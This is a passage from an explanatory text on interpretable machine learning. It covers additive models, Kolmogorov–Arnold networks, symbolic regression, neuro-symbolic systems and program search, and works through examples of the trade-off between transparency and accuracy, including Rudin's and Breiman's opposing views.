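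The original data can't settle whether an edit is right, which is a medical judgement. Patients with asthma did die less often in those hospitals, so a corrected model would probably look slightly worse on test patients from the same hospitals. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unedited model suitable for a health insurer, which wants to know what happens to patients under the usual care, but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

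Individual predictions are easy to work through. For example, a patient at a typical risk of 10% has log odds of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 to the log odds, which raises the risk to about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more, which raises it to about 30% or more.

Checking every plot becomes harder with more features. The readmission model had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to check them all. Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by how much they contributed to each patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk, the top four terms were the number of inpatient stays ever and in the last 12, 6 and 3 months. This ranking is useful for explaining an individual prediction, but a dangerous pattern like the asthma one could go unnoticed among thousands of other terms.

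### When the curves mislead

Those four counts also overlap, since a stay last month appears in all of them, so the model has to divide one effect among four curves. In the loan example, if the bank adds a column for "missed a due date" that always matches late payments, the 30-point effect of late payments splits into two effects of about 15 points each. Debt, at 20 points, then looks like the most important feature. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) says the one-feature-at-a-time procedure effectively mitigates such overlap. The procedure prevents column order from determining which column gets the effect, but a reader who looks at one curve at a time will still underestimate the effect of late payments.

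An analyst can detect this by looking for strongly correlated features, removing one, refitting the model, and checking whether the other's curve grows. Overlap between features also makes the model harder to correct. If the pneumonia team had deleted the asthma column and refitted, related features such as wheezing could have absorbed part of its effect. It is safer to keep the column during training and edit its term afterwards, although related terms may still include some of the asthma effect.

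*Explainable Boosting Machines*, part of the guide to the PiML software package, warns that adding too many pair terms can lead to overfitting and make the model harder to interpret. The extra terms may also improve predictions very little. In Caruana and colleagues' models, 10 pair terms raised the pneumonia AUC by 0.003, and 500 raised the readmission AUC by 0.004. Analysts should fit the model without pairs first and add them only while accuracy on new cases clearly improves. Strong effects in a heat-map corner with few cases are a sign of overfitting. Even without pairs, an EBM can be too long to read, because it includes at least one term for every feature, even irrelevant ones. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) addresses this problem for tables with many features.

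The curves describe exactly how the model computes its predictions, but they are easily misread as causal effects, when the model has learned only associations in the data. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement around 65 may have changed people's activity or insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but the second jump could also be an artefact. In his 2022 slides, Caruana warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human or policy effects.

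Some shapes reflect only how people recorded the data. For 91% of the pneumonia patients, the heart rate was entered as 0, meaning normal or not measured, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The curve still runs through that range, although there was no data to fit it to. Plotting the number of cases under each curve, as Agarwal and colleagues did, makes such gaps visible. In their tests on intensive-care records, their special neural-network units produced much more jagged curves than standard units did, with almost the same accuracy, so good predictions don't prove that a particular jump is real.

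### Readable parts in stronger models

Some recent methods start from a more powerful model and try to make its last step readable. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) starts with an ordinary neural network for tabular data. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's internal activations as a few active features from a larger dictionary. The output layer is then retrained and merged with the autoencoder's last layer. Both layers are linear, so the prediction becomes a weighted sum of dictionary features.

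The dictionary features have no names, so a separate program looks for a short rule that describes the cases that activate each one most strongly. On census data about income, one rule describes people who are unmarried, have an education level below 13, and have capital gains of at most 8,028. It covers 76% of the cases that strongly activate its feature, but another rule in the same model covers only 24%. For some features, the program finds no rule at all. The weighted sum is exact, but the rules used to name its features are post hoc explanations that may be incomplete.

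XNNTab was as accurate as the network it started from. Elhadri and colleagues measured macro F1, a score that penalizes missed cases and false alarms, averaged over all classes. On six of seven data sets, XNNTab was at most 0.02 below XGBoost, but on Covertype, the largest, it scored 0.878 against 0.942. A typical Covertype prediction also uses 115 active features, compared with about 3 for a spam filter. Elhadri and colleagues did not compare XNNTab with an additive model, so it is unclear whether it offers any advantage over an EBM, which is much easier to read.

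Other methods build on tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many other tables. They take a whole new training table as input and predict further rows without more training. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) presents KernelICL, which replaces the last part of such a network with a weighted average of known outcomes. If past borrowers who defaulted carry 30% of the weight for a new applicant, the predicted default risk is 30%, and a loan officer can look up those borrowers.

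On 55 data sets, KernelICL was right in 82.9% of cases, against 83.3% for TabICL, the foundation model it builds on. However, KernelICL's weights were spread as widely as if 29% of the training cases counted equally. With 1,000 past borrowers, the officer would have to review the equivalent of about 290 files. A version limited to five past cases, which makes the explanation short enough to read, was right in 81.3% of cases. The officer still can't see why the network scores those five borrowers as similar to the applicant.

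TICL³ explains predictions with feature effects instead of past cases. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, first fit one linear model, shared by all cases, to the predictions of a foundation model, TabICLv2. For each new case, they then fit a linear correction to the 400 training rows whose representations in TabICLv2 are most similar to that of the new case. The shared model and the correction add up to a separate linear formula for each case. Across 386 evaluations, TICL³ was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2. EBMs were 1.4 to 5.1 points behind TabICLv2 on the four benchmark collections. However, Eisenberg and colleagues limited training to 1,600 rows, which probably favours pretrained models.

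The formulas leave out much of the computation. A feature can have a coefficient of zero and still affect the prediction, because it helped determine which rows counted as similar. On ten of the data sets, TICL³'s shared linear model alone was right 76% of the time, and the local corrections raised this to 90%. Because these corrections differ from case to case, a hospital looking for something like the asthma pattern would have to search through many patients' formulas. GAMformer, an earlier foundation model that Miftachov and colleagues describe, avoids this by producing the curves of an additive model directly, which a doctor could inspect before using the model on any patient.

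## Learning formulas and programs in place of a standard network

Some models build interactions out of simpler parts, rather than adding a pair term for each one as additive models do. The result is still something a person may be able to read, such as a network of curves, a formula or a program.

### Networks made of curves

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) stacks additive models. Its first layer computes several sums of single-feature curves, and the next layer treats those sums as its own features. The name comes from a theorem by the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. Any continuous function of n variables, each between 0 and 1, equals

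f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Φ₁(s₁) + Φ₂(s₂) + … + Φ₂ₙ₊₁(s₂ₙ₊₁)

where each s is a sum of n curves, one for each variable, and each Φ is another function of a single variable. Addition is therefore the only operation that ever has to combine two variables.

Multiplication shows how this is possible, because

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2

The product xy equals ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2. For 3 and 4, this gives (49 − 9 − 16) / 2 = 12. A KAN needs two hidden units to compute it, one that adds x and y and one that adds x² and y². The curve leaving the first unit squares its input and halves the result, and the curve leaving the second multiplies its input by −½. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, trained a network with five hidden units to multiply, and pruning left two units that used this identity.

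The same trick works on the loan table. If d is 1 for high debt, l is 1 for late payments, and each is 0 otherwise, the risk in per cent is 10 + 10l + 10(d + l)². An applicant with both problems has a risk of 10 + 10 + 40 = 60 per cent. This small network is easy to read because d + l is the number of problems.

The theorem's one-variable functions can be jagged, even fractal, and impossible to learn by training, so machine-learning researchers had mostly dismissed the theorem as useless in practice. Liu and colleagues instead allow any number of layers and units, and assume that most functions in science have a smooth version of this structure.

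In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), each connection carries a learned curve instead of a weight, and the units only add their inputs. The curve is a spline, a sum of small fixed bumps spread along the axis, and training adjusts the height of each bump. Dividing the axis into more intervals adds bumps, which allows finer detail but can cause overfitting. In one test with 1,000 training cases, the error on new cases fell until each curve had about 50 intervals, and then rose.

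Getting from a trained KAN to a formula takes four steps:

1. Train with a penalty on the average size of the curves, plus a second penalty that favours a few large curves over many small ones.
2. Delete each unit whose incoming curves, or outgoing curves, are all close to zero.
3. Replace each remaining curve with a named function such as sine or logarithm. The program looks for constants that make c × f(ax + b) + d match the curve.
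4. Train those constants again.

On data generated from exp(sin(πx) + y²), this method returned exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)). The case was easy because the correct formula uses only functions from the program's list of candidates.

Liu and colleagues also tried a problem from research mathematics, predicting a property of knots called the signature from 17 other properties. A KAN with about 200 parameters was right for 81.6% of knots, against 78.0% for an earlier Google DeepMind network with 300,000 parameters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another group soon reached 80% with a standard network of 60 parameters, so the difference in size is little evidence of an advantage for KANs.

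The KAN formulas were less impressive. Mathematicians had already found a short ratio of three knot properties that is right 83.1% of the time. The only KAN formula to beat it, at 84.0%, is a complicated nesting of sines, tangents and exponentials, while one of the shortest scored 62.6%. A formula resembling the mathematicians' appeared only after Liu and colleagues told the program to look for a ratio of polynomials.

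### Accuracy and speed against standard networks

In their boldest accuracy claim, Liu and colleagues report that a KAN with about 100 parameters solved a differential equation with a squared error 100 times smaller than that of a standard network with about 10,000. The paper's caveats are quoted less often. KANs took about ten times as long to train, and the comparison may have been unfair because the equation's solution was itself a short formula. On a set of textbook physics equations, the two kinds of network did about equally well on average.

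*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared KANs with standard networks, also called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), first at equal numbers of parameters and then at equal amounts of arithmetic. KANs were better on seven of eight formula-fitting tasks with equal parameters, but only roughly level with equal arithmetic. Standard networks won on six of eight tabular data sets, all eight image data sets and both audio sets. Yu and colleagues then replaced the standard networks' fixed activation functions with splines, and the modified networks matched or beat KANs on every formula. The advantage on formulas therefore came from the splines and didn't depend on putting a separate one on each connection, which leaves readability as the main reason to choose a KAN.

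The two ways of counting differ because splines take many operations to compute. By Yu and colleagues' formulas, a connection with a five-piece cubic curve needs about 262 arithmetic operations, while an ordinary connection needs 2. Even at equal parameter counts, *PowerMLP* (2024) reports 564 operations for a tiny KAN and 36 for a standard network. At about 815,000 parameters, *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) reports 52.9 million operations for the KAN and 1.63 million for the standard network.

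Later comparisons on tabular and scientific data have produced conflicting results. Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?*, found KANs more accurate on nine of twelve tabular data sets. On most of them, however, the KAN had about sixteen times as many parameters, and nobody had tuned either model, so a larger standard network might have closed the gap. The KAN also took 629 seconds to train on the mushroom data, compared with 2 seconds for the standard network. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), by contrast, the best standard network was slightly but consistently more accurate, while the best KAN was much smaller and faster to train. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) notes that even studies designed to be fair often contradict one another. Much of the disagreement probably depends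 on whether researchers match the networks by layers, parameters or amount of computation.

Results on large image collections are clearer. Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025), in *Efficiency Bottlenecks of Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, rebuilt AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with learned curves. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, their version identified 42.8% of images correctly, compared with 56.6% for the original. It took four times as long per image and 48 days to train, while they estimate the original would take at most 3. Their version had about two-thirds as many parameters, which accounts for some of the lost accuracy, but it was slower despite being smaller.

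### Nearly nine hundred thousand curves

Size also weakens the case that KANs are readable. Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, put KAN layers into a small language model and recovered all 884,736 curves in them, of which only 0.4% were inactive. Looking at each curve for ten seconds would take more than 300 eight-hour days.

Many of the curves were simple because they were coarse, not because of anything the model had learned about language. When each curve had only two intervals, a formula from a short list, usually a cubic, closely fitted at least 93% of the most active curves. That share fell to 18.7% with five intervals and 13.3% with ten, although the models predicted text about equally well. Even a simple curve helps a reader only if its input has a known meaning. Inside a language model, the inputs are unnamed internal activations,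 so a formula may only relate one unnamed quantity to another.

No gain in performance offset this. On a test of picking the grammatical sentence from two nearly identical ones, the main versions with KAN layers and with standard layers all scored between 62.4% and 63.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Larger versions, with 286 million parameters, performed worse than a standard model.

KANs are therefore worth trying on scientific problems with a few meaningful inputs and a smooth relationship whose formula is still unknown. For ordinary tabular data, an additive model is easier to read. For images and language, there is not yet a good reason to replace a standard network with a KAN.

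### Searching for a formula directly

Symbolic regression skips the network and searches through mathematical expressions. A program such as PySR keeps a collection of candidate formulas, alters them at random by changing an operation or swapping parts, and keeps those that fit best for their length. The trade-off resembles the price of a leaf in a decision tree:

score = average error + λ × number of symbols

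Kepler's third law is T = a × √a, where T is the length of a planet's year and a is its distance from the Sun, both measured relative to Earth's. The table compares this law with two wrong formulas, first on accurate data for the six planets from Mercury to Saturn. The last column shows how they compare on Venus, Earth and Mars alone if the years of Venus and Mars were recorded 5% too short.

| Formula | Symbols | Average error, six planets | Average error, three planets with bad records |
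|---|---|---|---|
| T = a | 1 | 37% | 13% |
| T = 1.5a − 0.5 | 5 | 28% | 0% |
| T = a × √a | 4 | under 0.1% | 3.5% |

With a penalty of 1 point per symbol, Kepler's law wins easily on the accurate data, scoring about 4 against 33 and 38. On the flawed data it scores 7.5 and loses to the straight line, which scores 5. Changing the penalty doesn't help, because the straight line beats the law at any penalty below about 3.5 and T = a beats it at any penalty above about 3.1. The straight line would put Saturn's year at 13.8 Earth years, when it is 29.5. Small errors in data that cover a narrow range can make a wrong formula look better than the right one, and both are equally easy to read.

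In 2020, Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark reported that their program AI Feynman had recovered all 100 equations they took from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while the best earlier software found 71. They had generated the data from those equations. In SRBench, a 2021 comparison of symbolic regression programs, AI Feynman recovered far fewer equations when the data contained noise. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* leaves out synthetic data sets of this kind because they may favour models that can match the exact formula behind the data. Even without them, symbolic regression ranks near the top there for predicting quantities, but it needs a lot of computing time.

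Liu and colleagues call symbolic regression brittle because it either finds the formula or produces nothing useful, and they present KANs as more robust. KANs do have the advantage that they can fit a curve to a function outside the list of candidates, but their formulas can also be wrong. In a physics model of electrons, the boundary between trapped and moving electrons is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is energy and α and λ are settings of the model. The KAN's formula classified 99.0% of cases correctly and contained roughly these three terms, but it also included four that don't belong.

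Symbolic regression can replace a network when the problem has a few measured inputs, the data are clean and cover a wide range, and there is reason to expect a compact law. An engineer can then check the formula's units and its behaviour at extremes, which a network's weights don't allow. Symbolic regression can't replace a network on photographs or text, because a short formula in the pixels or letters is unlikely to exist.

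### Joining a network to explicit logic

Neuro-symbolic systems use a network for perception and leave the reasoning to rules that people can read. Robin Manhaeve and colleagues published one such system, DeepProbLog, in 2018. In one task, it is given images of two handwritten digits and must add them. A network turns each image into probabilities for the digits 0 to 9, and a one-line logical rule defines the answer as the first digit plus the second.

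Suppose the network gives the first image an 80% chance of being a 1 and 20% of being a 7, and the second a 90% chance of being a 2 and 10% of being a 3. The rule then assigns a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% to a sum of 3, 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% to a sum of 9, and so on. The training data label each pair with its correct sum but don't label the individual digits. If the sum is 3, training adjusts the network to raise that 72%, which pushes it towards reading the images as 1 and 2. Over many pairs, the network learns to recognise individual digits.

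The system doesn't have to learn arithmetic from examples, and if it already reads the digits correctly, it needs no retraining when the rule changes from addition to multiplication. However, it can require a lot of computation because it must consider every combination of readings, of which there are 100 for two single digits and a million for two three-digit numbers. Organizing the calculation efficiently avoids much of this work.

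The rule is readable, but its inputs may not mean what their names suggest. If every training pair has one even and one odd digit, a network could read every even digit as one too high and every odd digit as one too low. The system would then add 4 and 7 as 5 + 6 and correctly answer 11. The two errors would cancel in every training sum, so the system would get them all right despite misreading every digit. Given two 4s, however, it would add 5 + 5 and answer 10 instead of 8.

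Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues described a more dangerous case in 2023, with a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that confuses the two still stops every time. If engineers reuse it in an emergency vehicle with a rule that allows driving through red lights, the vehicle may drive at pedestrians, even though the written rules would look sensible in both vehicles.

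Shortcuts arise when the rule gives the same answer for different readings of the input. Suppose the bank trained a network to read scanned files, using only its decisions as labels. The bank refuses everyone with late payments and nobody else, so the training data wouldn't stop the network from reading debt at random. Labels with the four risks would fix this, because each combination of debt and late payments has a different risk. In the digit task, pairs of identical digits prevent shortcuts in the same way, since two 4s add up to 8 only if the network reads each of them as 4. Labeling some of the digits directly also helps. Anyone judging such a system, or an image model with named concepts, should check how accurate the intermediate readings are, as well as the final answers.

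A neuro-symbolic system suits tasks where people know the rules and only the perception is hard, such as reading a form and then applying a tax table. The rules replace the part of a network that would have had to learn them. The perception network remains opaque, and the approach offers little for tasks like recognising a face, where nobody can write the rules.

### Programs written by a language model

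A language model can also write the rules. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, starts with a simple program and separate code that scores its results. In each round, FunSearch gives the language model some of the best programs so far, and the model writes a new one. The scoring code runs the new program, and if it does well, FunSearch adds it to the collection for later rounds. This resembles symbolic regression, except that the candidates are computer code and a language model makes the changes instead of a random process.

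FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of points on a grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, with three positions in each, the grid has 6,561 points. The largest known cap set in that grid had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. FunSearch's output was a short program that ranks the points by which to try first, so mathematicians could study how the set was built as well as check it.

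AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on whole files of code. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. It also wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which the company says recovers 0.7% of its computing capacity on average. Google's engineers chose this rule over one based on a deep network partly because they could read and debug it.

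The language model that wrote the code is far more opaque than the networks it helps to replace. This hardly matters for a cap set, since anyone can check the 512 points without knowing where they came from. But the scoring code tests a scheduling rule only on certain workloads, so engineers have to read the rule to judge how it will behave on others. A program can be too long or too strange to understand even when every line is visible.

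Program search can replace a deep network where a computer can score each attempt and a fairly short program can do the job, as in scheduling, packing and parts of mathematics. It is much less useful for recognising images or holding a conversation, because a program that did either well would probably need to contain a trained network.

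## Measuring what transparency costs in accuracy

Anyone choosing between a transparent model and an opaque one needs to know how much their accuracy differs on the data at hand. The comparison can easily mislead if more work goes into one model than the other. In its developers' tests, IGANN, an additive model built from neural networks, could beat the explainable boosting machine (EBM). *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* often found the EBM ahead on data from the same collection, and attributes the disagreement to the earlier tests not allowing the EBM any terms for pairs of features. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to another kind of unequal comparison, which uses a decision-tree program from 1984 to represent transparent models against a deep network from 2018.

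A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Pick strong candidates of both kinds. On tables, the opaque candidates should include boosted trees, which generally outperform deep networks there, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026).
2. Give every candidate the same tuning budget. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, each method got at most 50 trial settings and 6,000 seconds.
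3. Test the tuned models on the same held-out cases, which neither training nor tuning has used.
4. Report the difference in accuracy with its uncertainty.
5. Work out what the difference means for the decisions that depend on the model.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and decision trees and moving through additive models to complex ones, so that the analyst can see what each step adds. *Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better* uses an even simpler baseline, a model that predicts the average for everybody. That baseline is worth including because it shows how much accuracy there is to gain.

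### One comparison worked through

Suppose a bank has tuned one model of each kind and tests both on the same 2,000 past applicants:

| | Transparent model right | Transparent model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model right | 1,645 | 55 |
| Opaque model wrong | 35 | 265 |

The opaque model is right for 1,700 applicants, or 85%, and the transparent one for 1,680, or 84%. The whole gap comes from the 90 applicants for whom only one model was right. With b for the 55, c for the 35 and n for the 2,000:

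- gap = (b − c) / n = 20 / 2,000 = 1.0 percentage point
- standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √89.8 / 2,000 ≈ 0.47 points
- 95% interval = gap ± 1.96 × standard error ≈ 0.07 to 1.93 points

So the opaque model is probably better, but the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 2 points. If the bank had decided beforehand to give up as much as 2 points for a model it can read, it could choose the transparent one, because the whole interval lies below that limit.

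Testing both models on the same people makes the interval much narrower. With a separate sample of 2,000 for each model, it would run from about −1.2 to 3.2 points, because one sample might contain harder cases. A smaller sample would also widen the interval. If both models were tested on the same 500 applicants, with the same rates of disagreement, it would run from about −0.9 to 2.9 points.

The calculation accounts only for chance in who ended up in the test set. Refitting both models on resampled training data would show how much the gap depends on the training cases. The gap may also change when the population does. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* includes tests in which the outcomes had a different distribution from those in training. Decision trees and polynomial regression fell in the rankings for predicting quantities in these tests, while a linear method that drops weak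 features held up better. A bank that will use its model on next year's applicants should therefore hold out its most recent applicants for testing.

A model that is one percentage point less accurate makes 100 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants, but some wrong decisions cost more than others. Suppose, among the 55, the transparent model refused 40 people who would have repaid and approved 15 who defaulted. Among the 35, the opaque model refused 5 good borrowers and approved 30 defaulters. Choosing the transparent model then means refusing 35 more good borrowers and approving 15 fewer defaulters. If one default costs the bank as much as ten good loans earn, the less accurate model is more profitable by the equivalent of 115 good loans, at the expense of people who would have repaid.

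### Rudin's claim and the case against it

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her claim concerns structured data with meaningful features. On such data, she says, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or rule lists once an analyst has prepared the data well.

She also thinks that readable models help analysts prepare the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpretable results exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. One of her complaints about DARPA's graph of the trade-off, which has no units and no data behind it, is that it appears to show several algorithms applied to one unchanging data set, which is not how real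 projects proceed.

The statistician Leo Breiman took the opposite view in 2001, arguing that simple, readable functions generally don't make the most accurate predictors. Restricting a model's form rules out some functions, and the best one may be among them. Suppose borrowers default exactly when they have an odd number of these three problems: high debt, late payments and a recent job loss. If all eight combinations are equally common, knowing about any two problems doesn't help predict default, so an additive model with every possible pair term does no better than guessing. A decision tree with eight leaves gets every case right. With twenty such problems, the tree would need about a million leaves, although a one-line formula would still work. Real credit data are unlikely to look like this, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* also says that additive models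 in general lose accuracy where interactions among many features dominate.

Rudin concedes that transparent models can take more computing and expertise to build, but for high-stakes decisions she thinks using a flawed model would be worse. She also suggests requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. This requirement would be useful whichever side is right, because the disagreement is mostly about how often the two kinds of model differ greatly in accuracy.

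### Why many good models make a simple one likely

An argument on Rudin's side starts from the number of good models. In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Breiman borrowed the name for data that many different models fit about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model f in a chosen class for which

error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

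where θ (theta) is a small margin. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, call the share of the class that belongs to this set the Rashomon ratio.

The loan example is small enough to list every possible rule. Suppose the bank wants a yes-or-no prediction of default, and the four kinds of applicant are equally common. Each kind gets a yes or a no, so there are 16 rules. The best one predicts default only for applicants with both problems and is wrong 25% of the time. Predicting default for nobody is wrong 30% of the time, and predicting it for everyone with late payments is wrong 35% of the time. Every other rule is wrong more often than that. With a generous margin of 10 percentage points, the Rashomon set contains 3 of the 16 rules, including two that are simpler than the best one.

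If a fault replaced half the recorded outcomes with coin tosses, the four risks would become 30, 35, 40 and 55%, and even the best rule would be wrong 37.5% of the time. Seven rules would then be within 10 points of it, including one that uses only debt. The late-payments rule would be 5 points behind instead of 10. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the Rashomon effect to this kind of noise. Noise helps simple models partly by limiting how accurate complex ones can be.

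Semenova and colleagues extend this to classes too large to count. They consider a complex class of models that contains a simpler class. They assume that every complex model has a close neighbour in the simpler class, and that the measure of error is smooth, so models with similar predictions have similar errors. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a complex model and everything close to it, it must also contain that model's simple neighbour, which is therefore nearly as accurate as the best complex model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that a larger set has room for more such neighbourhoods, each containing a simple model.

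For a rough sense of scale, Semenova and colleagues imagine drawing the class of simple models at random from 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, a class of 526 has at least a 99% chance of containing a good one. If only 0.1% are good, the class needs 5,156 models for the same chance. They acknowledge that nobody would really choose simple models at random.

Analysts can rarely measure the Rashomon set of a realistic class directly, but Semenova and colleagues propose a quick indirect test, which is to run several different algorithms, such as boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression. If they perform about equally well without overfitting, the set may be large, and a slow search for a small tree or point score is more likely to find an accurate one. The Broward County records fit this pattern, since a three-rule list did as well as every standard method.

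None of this guarantees a simple, accurate model for a particular problem. The result that matters in practice concerns errors on all future cases, which nobody can measure. Several algorithms may also perform alike because they all miss the same pattern. Even when a simple model exists, finding it can be a very hard search problem. "Simple" also has a mathematical meaning here. A polynomial of lower degree counts as simpler, for example, but a loan officer may still be unable to read it. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* concludes that a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity are generally incompatible, but this holds only to the extent that the simple models come close to the complex ones in accuracy.

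Models in the set can also produce different outcomes for the same person. The bank's two models differ by only 1 percentage point in accuracy, but they give different answers for 90 of the 2,000 applicants.

### What the benchmark studies found

Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, tuning all of them extensively over 68,500 runs. They found no strict trade-off between transparency and accuracy. This refutes the belief that only opaque models can be accurate, but it doesn't mean that the two groups were equally accurate on every dataset.

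*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers far more data, with 137 data sets for predicting quantities and 79 for yes-or-no outcomes. But it includes no opaque models, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using transparent ones. Its "sixteen methods" are nine for quantities and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, but four appear in both groups, so only twelve are distinct.

In this comparison, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of transparent model. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines (EBMs) ranked first, with symbolic regression close behind and ordinary linear models near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead and a simple probability method called naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods overlapped. No measured property of the data reliably predicted which method would be most accurate. An analyst who gives up after finding one transparent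 model 3 points behind may therefore have missed a more accurate one. Trying several takes computing time, and optimal trees took about 100 times as long to fit as greedy ones. The optimal trees were much smaller, but if anything slightly less accurate.

*Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, describes a study of nearly 100 data sets on subjects such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. For almost 70% of the data sets, a transparent model could replace the opaque one with no loss of accuracy. The loss was small on most of the data sets and very large on a few.

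An older result supports the same conclusion. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* cites David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of data sets. If predictive power means improvement over the baseline, the remaining 10% can be a small difference in accuracy. Suppose 30% of borrowers default, so predicting "no default" for everyone is wrong 30% of the time. If the best opaque model is wrong 20% of the time, a simple model with 90% of that improvement is wrong 21% of the time.

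Opaque models have improved since then. Kruschel and colleagues finished their runs by September 2024, before the current tabular foundation models came out. In the small-sample tests by Eisenberg and colleagues described earlier, EBMs trailed one such model by 1.4 to 5.1 points. In TabArena, a public benchmark that began in 2025 with 51 data sets, foundation models were also strongest on smaller tables, though boosted trees were still highly competitive. TabArena's main ranking is based on how often one method beats another, so a high position may reflect many tiny wins. The accuracy gap between transparent and opaque models has probably widened on small tables since Rudin made her claim. It is much less clear how much it has widened for a bank with 100,000 past borrowers.

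### The FICO challenge

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition with Google and several universities. Entrants received about 10,000 anonymised applications for credit secured on a home, and had to train an opaque model to predict who would fail to repay, then explain it. A team that included Rudin instead submitted a transparent model, which combined related features into subscores and the subscores into an overall risk. The team didn't win the main prize, but FICO gave it a separate award.

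INSEAD Knowledge describes what is probably this model as just under 1 per cent less accurate than an equivalent opaque one, and simple enough for an average bank customer to understand. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* gives another example, from a competition whose organisers believed no model could be both interpretable and accurate. Fitting an additive model with few terms to the competition's data took 3.15 seconds.

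The challenge is good evidence against assuming a trade-off without measuring it, but weaker evidence about other problems. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* suggests that success on data chosen for such a challenge bodes well for high-stakes problems in general, but the organisers wanted data that needed explaining, and such data need not be hard for simple models. Whether someone repays a loan also depends on events that no application form records, and most methods are right for only a little over 70% of these applicants. Many models should perform alike on a problem this noisy.

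### Large gaps behind small averages

An average accuracy loss can hide large differences between data sets. If a transparent model matches the opaque one on nine data sets and loses by 10 points on a tenth, its average loss is 1 point, even though people with the first nine problems would lose nothing and those with the tenth would probably reject the transparent model. XNNTab, the readable network described earlier, nearly matched boosted trees on most of its data sets but fell well behind on Covertype, the largest. Wins on some data sets can also cancel losses on others in the average.

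Large gaps are most likely where there are many cases, little noise and complicated interactions, because an opaque model then has a pattern to find and enough data to find it. Financial data, by contrast, are very noisy, and INSEAD Knowledge reports that analysts at Morgan Stanley found simple trading rules worked well on them. These conditions help predict the size of the gap, but the actual gap should be judged by the paired comparison on one's own data.

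### Why the result does not extend to images or language

Rudin's claim depends on features that are already meaningful. Single pixels aren't, so the claim doesn't extend to photographs, and small decision trees are of little use on them. Moving a dog slightly within a photograph changes thousands of pixels without changing the correct label, so a model has to build useful features out of the pixels first. Text poses a similar problem, because what a word contributes depends on the words around it.

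The Rashomon argument doesn't apply to image networks because it requires every complex model to have a simple model close to it. There may be many accurate image networks, but no small decision tree over pixels comes close to any of them. INSEAD Knowledge accepts that an opaque model may be the only feasible option for tasks such as face recognition or running a chatbot.

People can sometimes turn an image into a table, as when a radiologist records the size and shape of a tumour. A point score may predict well from those measurements, but a fair test would compare it with a network that uses the original scan, because the table leaves out anything the radiologist didn't record. Rudin agrees that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but she claims that designers can build some forms of interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy.

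## Building named concepts and prototypes into image models

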